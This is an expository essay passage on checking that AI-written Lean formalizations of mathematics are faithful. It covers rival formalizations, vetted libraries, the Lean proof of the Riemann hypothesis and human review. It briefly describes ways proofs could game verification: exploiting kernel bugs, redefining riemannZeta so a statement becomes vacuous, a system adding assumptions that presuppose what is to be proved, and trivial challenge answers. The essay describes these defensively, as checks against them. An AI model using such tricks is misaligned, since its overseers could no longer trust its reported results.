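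Dai and colleagues use HumanEval/135, a programming exercise, as their running example. Given a list, the program must return the largest position at which an entry is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. They asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications. Only five were correct, and eight others made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is 1, counting from 0, but the faulty specification also accepts −1. A vote among the specifications therefore selects the faulty version, with eight votes to five for the correct one.

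To make shared mistakes less likely, the system has the model write the specification in two artificial languages, built specially for each task:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program treats each draft as a tree and cuts it into fragments in two different ways. The fragments become the building blocks of two languages, with slots where other blocks fit.
3. A solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every draft, but never with trees of the same shape.
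4. The model writes ten specifications in each language. The system accepts one only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

One language might build the formula "if p then q" from two blocks, "if p then …" and q, while the other might build it from three, "if … then …", p and q. The meaning is the same, but the model cannot copy the structure of its first answer. Dai and colleagues call such languages contrapuntal, after music in which independent melodies fit together. In HumanEval/135, both languages contained blocks that restrict when −1 is allowed, and the specifications the system accepted were correct.

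The comparison methods were voting and a round trip, which translates a specification into English and back, then checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. A specification counted as correct if it allowed the right outputs in the tests and caught every buggy program.

| Exercises | Model | Correct among accepted, best other method | Correct among accepted, two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
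| HumanEval+ | GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, no thinking | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, no thinking | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3.6-Flash, thinking | 57.9% | 63.9% |

The average relative gain is 12.0 percent on HumanEval+ and 42.9 percent on LiveCodeBench, a harder collection. GPT-5.4 mini, whose share nearly doubled, accounts for much of the LiveCodeBench gain. In one of the six settings, the round trip did slightly better.

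The system also accepted a specification for far fewer tasks than voting did, 29.8 percent against 73.3 percent on HumanEval+ and 8.8 percent against 48.8 percent on LiveCodeBench. The lower rates are mostly justified, since the drafts included a correct specification for only 39.2 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks.

The effect on shared errors was modest. Among pairs of incorrect specifications, the share wrong in the same way fell from 25.2 to 21.9 percent on HumanEval+ and from 10.1 to 5.7 percent on LiveCodeBench. The versions in both languages come from the same ten drafts, so a misreading shared by all ten can survive in both.

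Nobody has tried comparing rival formalizations of research conjectures. A solver can often decide whether two short specifications are equivalent, but comparing two versions of a conjecture may be as hard as proving them. Once both are proved, they are trivially equivalent, even if they mean different things. The nearest mathematical counterpart would be to formalize the same objects from different definitions and prove that the definitions agree, as the early definitions of computability were shown to. Höhn's sporadic groups and those in Tau Ceti would be a natural pair to try.

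### Separating cases

In the adversarial form of the proposal, a rival formalizer earns a reward for finding a concrete case where its version and another's give different results. A person then rules on the case without having to read the code.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, July 2026) describes Monty, a system that implements most of this procedure, though without training a rival on such a reward. Monty formalizes sentences about Java programs. One sentence reads roughly: if the index is valid, the value there after insertion will be the inserted element. Two of the versions that a language model proposed looked faithful. Monty used fuzz testing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs, and found that one version crashes when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object", while the other handles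 it. The user only has to say what should happen in that case, and Monty keeps the version that fits. Choosing questions for a user in this way is a kind of active learning.

The evidence that this works is limited. Liu and colleagues used the known correct answer to simulate the user. With their larger main model, only 15 of 541 tasks reached this stage with a correct version among the last two, and Monty chose correctly in 13 of them.

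A conjecture has no inputs to test, so a case that distinguishes two formalizations has to come from inside the statement. The two versions of Erdős problem 124 may both be true, in which case no large number distinguishes them. But the easier version counts 5 = 3⁰ + 4¹ as a sum of powers of 3, 4 and 7, and the harder version does not. A number theorist can immediately understand the question of whether it should count, but that does not settle how Erdős would have answered.

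Searching for such cases can also reveal faults that other tests miss. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a formalization of "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective" that replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. It passed their probes, and they class the change as a difference of convention that provability cannot detect. But the monoid version is false. One counterexample maps the non-negative whole numbers, combined by addition, to the numbers 0 and 1, combined by taking the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1. This map is a homomorphism with a trivial kernel, since only 0 goes to 0, but it is not injective, since 1 and 2 both go to 1. A search for a case that separates the monoid version from a rival formalization could have found this one.

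Disagreement between formalizations seems to be a dependable sign of error. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, had pairs of isolated AI formalizers work on four hardware designs, and all 45 disagreements between them involved a real error. When the formalizers agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

### When every rival makes the same mistake

Another of Shashank's tasks was a program for gift cards. A card may hold at most $500, loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the program must refuse "a load that would take it over". Under a literal reading of that last rule, the program must accept a load of $495.01 on an empty card, but the bonus then raises the balance to $500.01, so the rules contradict each other. Both formalizers and all three models that wrote the code counted the bonus towards the limit. This removed the contradiction, and the system certified all three programs although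 they broke the literal rule. A shop might well prefer this reading, but the system should have prompted the user to choose between the two.

Shashank then added a rival told to use the reading that none of the others had chosen. The resulting disagreement eliminated the three false certificates. Across ten programming tasks, such rivals also blocked 12 of 87 correct certificates. They worked only because a model had already flagged the relevant phrase as ambiguous.

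Using models from different companies does not eliminate false agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a rate of 9.8 percent within model families and 8.9 percent across them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on six of 198 science questions. The paper sets two of these aside and traces each of the other four to a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared.

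Adding rival formalizations can make unanimous agreement less trustworthy. Suppose 10 percent of questions lead to the same wrong formalization every time. On the rest, each formalization is independently right 80 percent of the time, and no two wrong ones match. When two formalizations agree, they are right about 85 percent of the time, but when ten agree, they are right only 49 percent of the time. This is because ten formalizations are seldom all right on an ordinary question but always agree on a misleading one.

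Comparing rival formalizations works worst when the source text is faulty. The website's statement of Erdős problem 75 left out a condition, so every formalization based on it would have left it out too. Rival formalizations therefore need different sources as well as different methods.

### Whether the rivals could rule on the case themselves

A majority vote among rival formalizations could be taken without modelling human intent, but it may not settle a case on which they disagree. The task in HumanEval/154 is to determine whether the second of two words, or any rotation of it, occurs inside the first, but the problem doesn't specify the answer when the second word is empty. Dai and colleagues found that eight of ten specifications in one artificial language required the answer "no" in that case, while all ten in the other required "yes", so the majority answer depended on the language.

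A field convention could help here, since computer scientists usually say that the empty word occurs in every word. In the necklace example, though, a rival formalizer working only from the conventions would have no reason to suspect that a jeweller was asking.

It is sometimes unnecessary to choose between rival formalizations. If one version implies the others by a proof that actually uses it, proving that version answers them all, much as one theorem met both sets of conditions for Erdős problem 728. However, the strongest version may be false, or much harder to prove than the one people wanted. In that case, the answer can be conditional, such as 14 if turning a necklace over makes a different necklace and 13 if it doesn't. The jeweller can choose the number that applies without reading any Lean.

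A person may still face many such choices. In a fully automated run on the gift-card task, Shashank's system asked 24 questions. A rival rewarded for any difference would also have an incentive to submit cases that nobody cares about, such as division by zero, which Lean defines to give 0. Ranking the cases by importance would save people work, but it requires some idea of what the person asking wants to know.

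## Trusted definition libraries

People can also save effort by checking definitions in advance. Experts decide once how to define "group" or "the Riemann zeta function" in Lean and add the definitions to a shared library. Anyone who later states a conjecture in those terms writes only a few lines, and a reader can compare those lines with the conjecture without rechecking the underlying definitions. This approach still relies on human judgement, but people do most of the judging before the conjecture is formalised.

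Someone still has to read the last few lines. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians who let AI write their Lean code to learn to read Lean statements.

The proposal had its most prominent test on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, but the statement is one line and was already in Mathlib.

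### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1. A standard construction, analytic continuation, extends it to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

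Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Mathlib's version. Its clauses, in order, are:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or any later trivial zero, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

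Reading even this line requires some knowledge of Lean. The third clause has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. In the last clause, 1/2 means a half only because it appears in a comparison with a real number. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 1/2 would otherwise be 0.

The statement excludes s = 1, where ζ has no value, because a Lean function must return something for every input. Mathlib's formula for ζ contains the term 1/(1 − s), and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so at s = 1 this term becomes 0 instead of infinite. The remaining terms give about −0.98, a number with no mathematical significance. If they had given 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and the hypothesis would be false without the exclusion.

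Most of the line's meaning is in the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is long and does not look like the textbook one. A reader can avoid checking it directly, because Mathlib also contains proofs that the function equals the sum above wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a classical theorem, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties, so a mistake in the definition that changed the function anywhere except at 1 would have made one of them unprovable. The reader still has to know that this is the function Riemann was asking about.

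Earlier use of the definitions is further evidence that they are correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on a wider project in Mathlib, which also produced a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, that infinitely many primes have the form a + kn when a and n have no common factor. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Buzzard set out four questions on the Xena blog to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

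| Buzzard's question | The communities' answer |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Yes. It is Mathlib's statement, which experts in Lean and number theory have carefully vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Yes. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Yes. Two independent tools matched the theorem with Mathlib's statement. |
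| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | No. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. |

No computer can answer the first question, but answering it took the least new work because the experts had already vetted the statement. The proposal is meant to save work in this way.

Answering the second question mostly requires hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Claude's earlier proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

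The fourth question became pressing because AI agents are good at finding kernel bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. According to that proof, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. But the consistency result is itself a Lean theorem, and somebody had to read its statement to know that it means this.

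### How a tool matches 17 million lines to one

Buzzard's third question is meant to catch substituted definitions. Suppose a submission states the Riemann hypothesis in a line identical to Mathlib's but has redefined `riemannZeta` to equal 1 everywhere. The function then has no zeros, so the "Riemann hypothesis" is vacuously true and has a very short proof. Nobody would find the change by reading 17 million lines.

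Reservoir's *Comparator* documents how comparator, which also checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, prevents this:

1. Someone writes a challenge file, which contains the statements with placeholders instead of proofs.
2. The tool compiles the challenge and the submission separately, each in an isolated environment, and exports them as plain data that cannot run as a program.
3. It checks that each statement is the same in both exports. It also compares every definition that the statement uses, and every definition behind those.
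4. It checks that the proofs assume only the permitted axioms.
5. One or more kernels check the exported proofs.

The redefined zeta function would fail at step 3, even though the top line is unchanged.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the challenge file imported only Mathlib, a restriction that a participant in a Zulip Chat Archive thread had recommended because it provides a clear target. Con-leche, whose code was written separately, can make the same comparison, and both tools found that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's. Sutherland's page lists a con-leche run time of less than four minutes on 64 processor threads. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so an AI from the company behind the proof also helped to verify it. But anyone can repeat the checks without trusting Claude, because Sutherland published digital fingerprints of the files, and the challenge file's fingerprint matches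 one that a separate project had published.

The exported challenge contains five statements and 51,692 declarations, which are Lean's definitions, theorems and similar items. People read the statements and rely on Mathlib for nearly everything else. The Lean Language Reference requires people who use comparator to either trust everything the challenge file imports or validate it by hand.

### The statements that came with the release

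Only one of the five headline statements comes from Mathlib. The release defines the other four, and three of those concern Dirichlet L-functions, which generalize ζ. A Dirichlet character χ assigns a complex number to each whole number in a repeating pattern that respects multiplication, and its L-function is the sum of χ(n)/n^s, again extended by analytic continuation. The most general statement, called the generalized Riemann hypothesis, is that if a zero of any Dirichlet L-function has real part strictly between 0 and 1, that real part is 1/2.

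The word "strictly" is essential because a version that included real part 0 would be false. Let χ(n) be 1 for odd n and 0 for even n. Its L-function is 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which equals (1 − 2^(−s))·ζ(s). The first factor is zero at every integer multiple of 2πi/log 2 ≈ 9.06i, and all of these zeros have real part 0.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the clauses by removing them and checking which zeros are then admitted. It uses Lean and Mathlib to prove that the strict inequalities exclude genuine zeros. One of these zeros, at s = 0, matters even for primitive characters, those not derived from a character with a shorter period.

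The proof rules out a strip that is too wide, but not one that is too narrow. If the release had covered only zeros with real part between 1/4 and 3/4, the theorem would be true but weaker, and a reader would have to notice the restriction.

The communities certified only Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so other readers had to check the L-function statements. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a check that displays all five theorems as Lean states them and explains why they express the two hypotheses. Con-leche also matched all five with the challenge file. But for the L-functions, that file has to repeat the release's wording, so the match shows that the underlying definitions are Mathlib's, not that the wording is right.

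Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, another formalization, covers primitive characters and lists the trivial zeros to exclude instead of restricting attention to a strip. These zeros are the negative odd numbers for some characters, 0 and the negative even numbers for others, and the negative even numbers without 0 for ζ itself. As a further check, a prover could check that the release's statement implies this one. The release's definitions rest on Mathlib, so people have only about twenty lines to read. The proposal therefore works here too, although nobody had vetted these statements in advance.

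### Where vetted definitions run out

A correct definition can be the wrong one for a new statement. The extended Riemann hypothesis makes the same claim as the Riemann hypothesis, but about Dedekind zeta functions. Each number field, a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers, has its own Dedekind zeta function. Google DeepMind deliberately leaves this hypothesis out because Mathlib's `dedekindZeta` is only the infinite sum, without its analytic continuation, and Lean returns 0 where the sum diverges.

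For the rational numbers, the Dedekind zeta function should be ζ. At s = 1/4, however, Mathlib's `riemannZeta` is about −0.81, while its `dedekindZeta` is 0. This spurious zero, with real part 1/4, means that the obvious Lean version of the extended Riemann hypothesis can be disproved in Lean. The sum is defined correctly, but a reader who checked only the top line would probably assume from the name that `dedekindZeta` was the analytically continued function.

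For other conjectures, the library lacks the definitions altogether. The Hodge conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. Such a shape has Hodge classes, algebraic objects that record certain features of its geometry. The conjecture is that every Hodge class comes from smaller shapes of the same kind inside the original shape. The cycle class map turns those smaller shapes into classes. Mathlib does not have this map, which is one reason the proposed Lean statement needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

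An error in those lines could make the formal conjecture false, for example if the map sent every smaller shape to 0, or trivially true, if the definition of a Hodge class were so strict that only 0 qualified. A proof of the formal statement for finite simple groups gave strong evidence that its 5,600 lines of definitions were correct, but the Hodge conjecture has no proof, so its definitions lack that evidence.

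Small error rates add up over a long chain of definitions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a statement needs 200 new definitions and that each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault. The chance of at least one serious fault is then 18 percent. If each definition has a 1 in 100 chance instead, the overall chance rises to 87 percent.

Larger libraries could fill such gaps. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents 16 million lines of Lean based on a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Permanent tags link every Lean declaration to the original text, so a reader can at least compare the two. But people would have to vet far more definitions.

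### Tau Ceti and the move to rubrics

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a large library without having people vet each definition. Humans write and review roadmaps of the mathematics to formalize. AI agents write the Lean code, and other AI agents review it using human-written rubrics, which include checks for misformalizations, vacuous statements and difficulties that an author has merely moved elsewhere. Humans can raise issues about the code, but AI makes the repairs.

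Tau Ceti's documentation describes AI-made definitions as "a priori, untrustworthy". The library's founders expect trust to come later, as contributors prove more theorems from the definitions and connect them with other parts of mathematics. This applies the argument from consequences to a whole library.

The Dedekind zeta function illustrates how that could work. Suppose a roadmap asks for "the Dedekind zeta function" without mentioning analytic continuation. An AI writer might supply the bare sum, and an AI reviewer might accept it. If the roadmap also asks for the functional equation, which relates the values at s and 1 − s, the mistake will surface because the bare sum does not satisfy that equation. This check works only if a person has asked for the right theorem.

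So Tau Ceti mostly shifts human judgement to other decisions rather than removing it. People choose the objects and many of the theorems used to test them, and they decide what reviewers should count as a fault. The project is also developing trials in which human and AI judges assess the reviewers by comparing rival reviews. One human decision can now cover thousands of lines of code, which saves a lot of work but also means that a bad decision affects more of the code.

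AI review can find real mismatches. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, AI agents compared the site's claims with the 26 Lean files behind them. Six kernels accepted every file, but the agents found thirteen statements that claimed more than the files proved, and the site corrected them. The agents listed another twenty problems for later, and nobody measured how many they missed.

Building trust through later theorems also requires somebody to use the definitions, and AI-made code does not always attract users. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team working on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions. A company's AI formalized the result first, but the team found it easier to redo the work properly, still with help from AI, than to clean up that code. Tau Ceti aims for reuse, so it may do better.

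### What a science-only AI could do with a vetted library

A science-only AI could do everything that comparator does, since matching definitions and checking proofs require no information about people. It could also prove the theorems that single out ζ, or discover that the obvious extended hypothesis is false. Tau Ceti's reviews currently run on Claude and Codex, so they are not evidence that a science-only AI could review definitions.

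Some questions leave part of the formal statement for the solver to fill in. In Reservoir's example, the solver must supply a statement and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove it equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Reservoir requires an additional, "potentially human" verifier for all such challenges.

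A rule that allows only "true" or "false" as answers would fix this example without modelling people. A rule is harder to write for a question such as "How many necklaces can one make from n beads?" A solver could define its answer as the number of necklaces with n beads, which is correct but useless. The person probably wants a formula that is easy to calculate, and how easy it has to be depends on what they want it for.

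Vetting also does not determine which statement somebody needs. Sutherland uses "GRH" for Dirichlet L-functions only, and *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* notes that the release does not cover Dedekind zeta functions. But a mathematician who asks whether GRH has a proof may be working with number fields and need the Dedekind version. The released theorem is enough if the field comes from adding √−1 to the rationals, because its zeta function is then ζ times a Dirichlet L-function, but it is not enough if the field comes from adding the cube root of 2. A science-only AI could work out both answers, but the mathematician would have to tell it which field matters.

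## Community review of formal statements

The argument for leaving fidelity checks to people assumes that people are good at judging fidelity. Few formal statements get as much expert attention as Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis. In more ordinary reviews, experts often disagree with each other and miss errors that AI systems find, though they also catch errors that AI systems miss.

### How often reviewers agree

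*Beyond Compilation* measures how often reviewers agree on whether a formal statement is faithful. Three reviewers with graduate training in mathematics or computer science scored AI-written Lean versions of textbook statements from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or 10 counted as faithful. On a random sample of 59 statements, pairs of reviewers agreed in 76 to 91 percent of cases. On 69 versions that an AI judge had rejected, they agreed in only 70 to 75 percent. Most of those 69 were unfaithful, so reviewers would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was between 0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

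One rejected version states that any nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook statement is meant for invertible matrices, but the Lean version allows any matrix, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis without containing the identity. The three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. A reader who knows the algebra but not Mathlib's convention for inverses could easily give this version a 10.

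In other cases, reviewers agree on the facts but apply different standards. One Lean version states that a map is injective but omits that it is a homomorphism, because the map's type already guarantees this. Two reviewers rejected this version and one accepted it.

Taking the majority verdict does not remove the problem. The majority called 12 of the 69 versions faithful, and checks in Lean later confirmed errors in two of them. One was false because it was missing the hypothesis a ≤ b.

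### Review in Formal Conjectures

Every contribution to *Formal Conjectures* needs approval from human reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Before the public release in May 2025, Mathlib maintainers and other experts also audited the general setup and the first problems. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent submissions involve AI tools. Reviewers now use language models to compare statements with their sources and run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on submissions before accepting them. AlphaProof also regularly tries to prove or disprove statements already in the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations.

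The project encourages contributors to add test statements for each new definition, and the collection now has more test statements (2,144) than open conjectures. An early definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. Powers above the polynomial's degree have coefficient 0, which is even, so no polynomial qualified. Anyone who had tried to prove a test statement, such as that 1 + x has odd coefficients, would have discovered the mistake.

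Many errors still get through. By 2 October 2026 the project had merged 511 misformalization fixes and contained 3,604 formalized statements, as Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but it is not an error rate. One fix can correct several statements, one statement can need several fixes, and nobody knows how many errors remain. (The total of 7,559 statements given earlier is larger because it includes tests and other supporting statements.)

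A random sample gives a better idea of the error rate. The project drew 100 statements from those not marked as open problems, and manual and AI-assisted checks later showed that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of the 14 were still valid problems and no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

*Formal Conjectures* also classifies 291 of the fixes by cause. In 252, the original text was accurate and explicit but the translation was wrong. Another 23 involved conventions the text left unstated, and 16 involved faults in the source. A careful reader of the text and the Lean code could therefore have caught most of the known errors without insight into what an author had in mind, which supports the view that reading mathematical language is usually enough. The count may exaggerate this, since a plain translation error is easier to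 recognize than a misjudged intention.

### Fifty theorems from the Annals of Mathematics

Browning and colleagues, a group that includes Buzzard, tried to get the statements right before releasing them. They read all 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published between 2020 and mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections. They rated how hard each paper's main result would be to state in Lean, from 1 if Mathlib already had every definition to 5 if the definitions would be a major research project. They then formalized 50 results by hand over ten months, 47 of them rated 1 or 2, and reviewed each statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper.

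After that, they had Claude Fable 5 audit each file against the paper, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol and then Fable 5 again. They prompted the models to find subtle errors in the statements and the definitions behind them, and suggested testing special cases and looking for a surprisingly simple proof or disproof.

| Outcome of the AI audit | Papers |
|---|---|
| No issue of mathematical significance | 32 |
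| The paper itself omits an assumption, and the theorem is false without it | 7 |
| The Lean formalization contains a mistake | 11 |

More than a fifth of the formalizations therefore contained a mistake, even after experts had written and reviewed them with unusual care. The formalized theorems were also mostly the easiest to state. The other 157 would need many definitions that Mathlib lacks, and each new definition could introduce another error.

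The assumptions missing from the papers are nearly all trivial. For example, Manjul Bhargava's theorem on van der Waerden's conjecture concerns polynomials of degree n with leading coefficient 1 and integer coefficients of size at most H. It bounds the number whose Galois group is not the full symmetric group by a constant times H^(n−1). For n = 2, these are the quadratics that factor, and their number grows like H log H, which is faster than H, so the theorem needs the assumption that n ≥ 3.

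Without reading the paper, a prover could find that the case n = 2 fails, but not whether Bhargava or the formalizers had left out the condition. Other slips were harder to repair. A paper by Alexander Smith defines a constant as the "least real number" in a set that has no lower bound. The human reviewers noticed this and changed "least" to "greatest", which agrees with the definition in another paper that Smith co-wrote. They also noticed that two sets in a paper by Alex Cohen had to be measurable, and confirmed this with him. Erdős is dead, so nobody can ask him about his problems, but Browning and colleagues thank 12 authors for answering questions.

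People also decided what to do with each of the AI models' findings, judging whether it mattered mathematically and whether the fault was in the Lean code or the paper. They changed a statement only to match what its author presumably intended. The figure of 32 papers without a significant issue also depends on these judgements.

Finding a possible error and judging whether it is one are therefore separate tasks. The experts missed the eleven mistakes but recognized them once an AI model had pointed them out. This supports leaving the judgment to people, but not the search. A science-only AI could do part of the search by testing special cases, but Browning and colleagues do not describe the eleven mistakes, so it is unclear how many such an AI would have found. The models they used were general-purpose and had read the papers.

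Since the release, nobody has found another misformalization in the dataset. By 2 October, Lean proofs existed for 40 of the 50 statements. Those proofs show that the 40 statements are true, but not that the statements are as strong as the papers' claims.

### Errors that AI checks left for people

People also find errors after AI systems have approved a statement. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimization into Lean. One AI agent wrote each statement, a second compared it with the source, and a third repaired it until the second agent approved it. Other agents then proved all the statements.

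Four experts reviewed the results, with two reading each paper. They judged 21 of the 494 items unfaithful. These came from seven of the 20 papers, and the worst-affected paper had six among its 24 items. Some items could have become unfaithful after the AI check, because the system may add an assumption to a statement when repeated attempts at a proof fail. This is acceptable if the paper relies on the assumption elsewhere. But in one case that Bai and colleagues describe, the new version assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to derive.

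The review took nearly a thousand readings of individual items, about 250 per expert. That is manageable for 20 papers, but other releases are much larger. Buzzard counted around 38 OpenAI theorems, out of 290, whose Lean code omits the main result. This required only comparing the code's headline theorem with the paper's, which takes no subtle judgement. Yet in November, a month after the release, Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that nobody had done such checks systematically.

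A formal statement of a lemma from a preprint is harder to check than one of a famous conjecture. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow doubted that an average referee could verify that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint, even with the author's cooperation. A well-known conjecture can have one agreed Lean statement that many people have read, whereas the lemma has only its author's version.

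### Tools for reviewers

Several projects try to make better use of reviewers' time. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, in which each paper has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements. A language model translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, because otherwise it could repeat what the paper says and hide a mistake in the Lean code. A second model compares the translation with the paper's original statement, and a dashboard shows a human reviewer all the versions side by side.

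This makes a statement easier to read, but a person still has to read it. By July 2026 the library covered 20 complete papers in nearly a million lines of Lean, and people had made little use of the dashboard. Garg calls human checking the key bottleneck. Thompson sampling, for example, is a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. Garg has written papers in this field but could not readily tell whether the library defined the method correctly.

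Reviewers can also lose track of a statement if it keeps changing while agents work on the proof. In *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture*, Zhang, Delaval and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by keeping the final statements in separate files from the proofs and forbidding agents to change a statement once the team had frozen it. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved, says that every closed three-dimensional space in which all loops can shrink to a point is a three-dimensional sphere. The Lean proof has about three million lines, too many for anyone to review, so mathematicians reviewed the final theorem and key statements among about 90 intermediate milestones.

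Each review had two passes. Reviewers first compared the written statement with the mathematical sources, then inspected the full statement that Lean had constructed from it, including everything the code left implicit. The second pass can reveal errors like one in *Formal Conjectures*. Erdős problem 944 is the question of whether graphs with a certain property exist. The Lean version required such a graph on a set of points V, but an earlier line in the file had already introduced V. Lean therefore took V to be an arbitrary set, possibly with a single point, instead of letting the solver choose it. The line requiring the graph looks correct, but the full statement shows that V is fixed in advance.

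An approved statement can also change meaning when somebody edits a definition it uses. Che and colleagues give the example of a function, `clamp`, that moves a number x into the range from lo to hi. Suppose a colleague changes its definition from max(lo, min(hi, x)) to min(hi, max(lo, x)). The two definitions agree whenever lo ≤ hi, but for lo = 5, hi = 0 and x = 7, the first gives 5 and the second gives 0. Every proof in their example file still compiles after the change, and the text of every theorem stays the same.

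ProofPatch, a tool by Che and colleagues, stores each review decision with digital fingerprints of the statement and of the project definitions it depends on. If the statement or one of those definitions changes and Lean cannot confirm that the change is harmless, the decision goes back to a reviewer. Che and colleagues tested the tool on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files, treating all 12,898 theorems in them as already reviewed. ProofPatch reopened 118 decisions, including 78 that a tool comparing only the text of each statement would have missed. Such records save reviewers from repeating work, but they also preserve mistaken approvals.

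### How Epoch AI checked its Erdős problems

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI in which an AI system has to prove or disprove 68 open Erdős conjectures in Lean. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, did the human check of the formal statements.

*Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the statements. Where it offered several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one. Comparator checks each submitted proof against the chosen statement, as it did for the Riemann hypothesis.

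When a problem contained several possible questions, Adamczewski and Bloom chose the one that best captured the problem's "spirit", usually the hardest. They also had to adapt the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points at distance 1 have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

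These choices can decide whether a problem counts as solved. In an earlier study, an AI agent attempted 353 Erdős statements from *Formal Conjectures* and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Part of problem 741 asks about "density", which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, while a third version remains open.

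Few people, if any, could judge these statements better than Bloom. But he also maintains the wording on the website and selected the problems, so if he misread one, the error could pass uncorrected from the website into the benchmark.

### Few reviewers and shared blind spots

The same experts work on several projects. *Formal Conjectures* thanks six people for auditing it before its release, and two of them, Buzzard and Bhavik Mehta, also worked on the *Annals* dataset. A reviewer has to know both Lean and the relevant field, and AI systems now produce statements much faster than people learn both.

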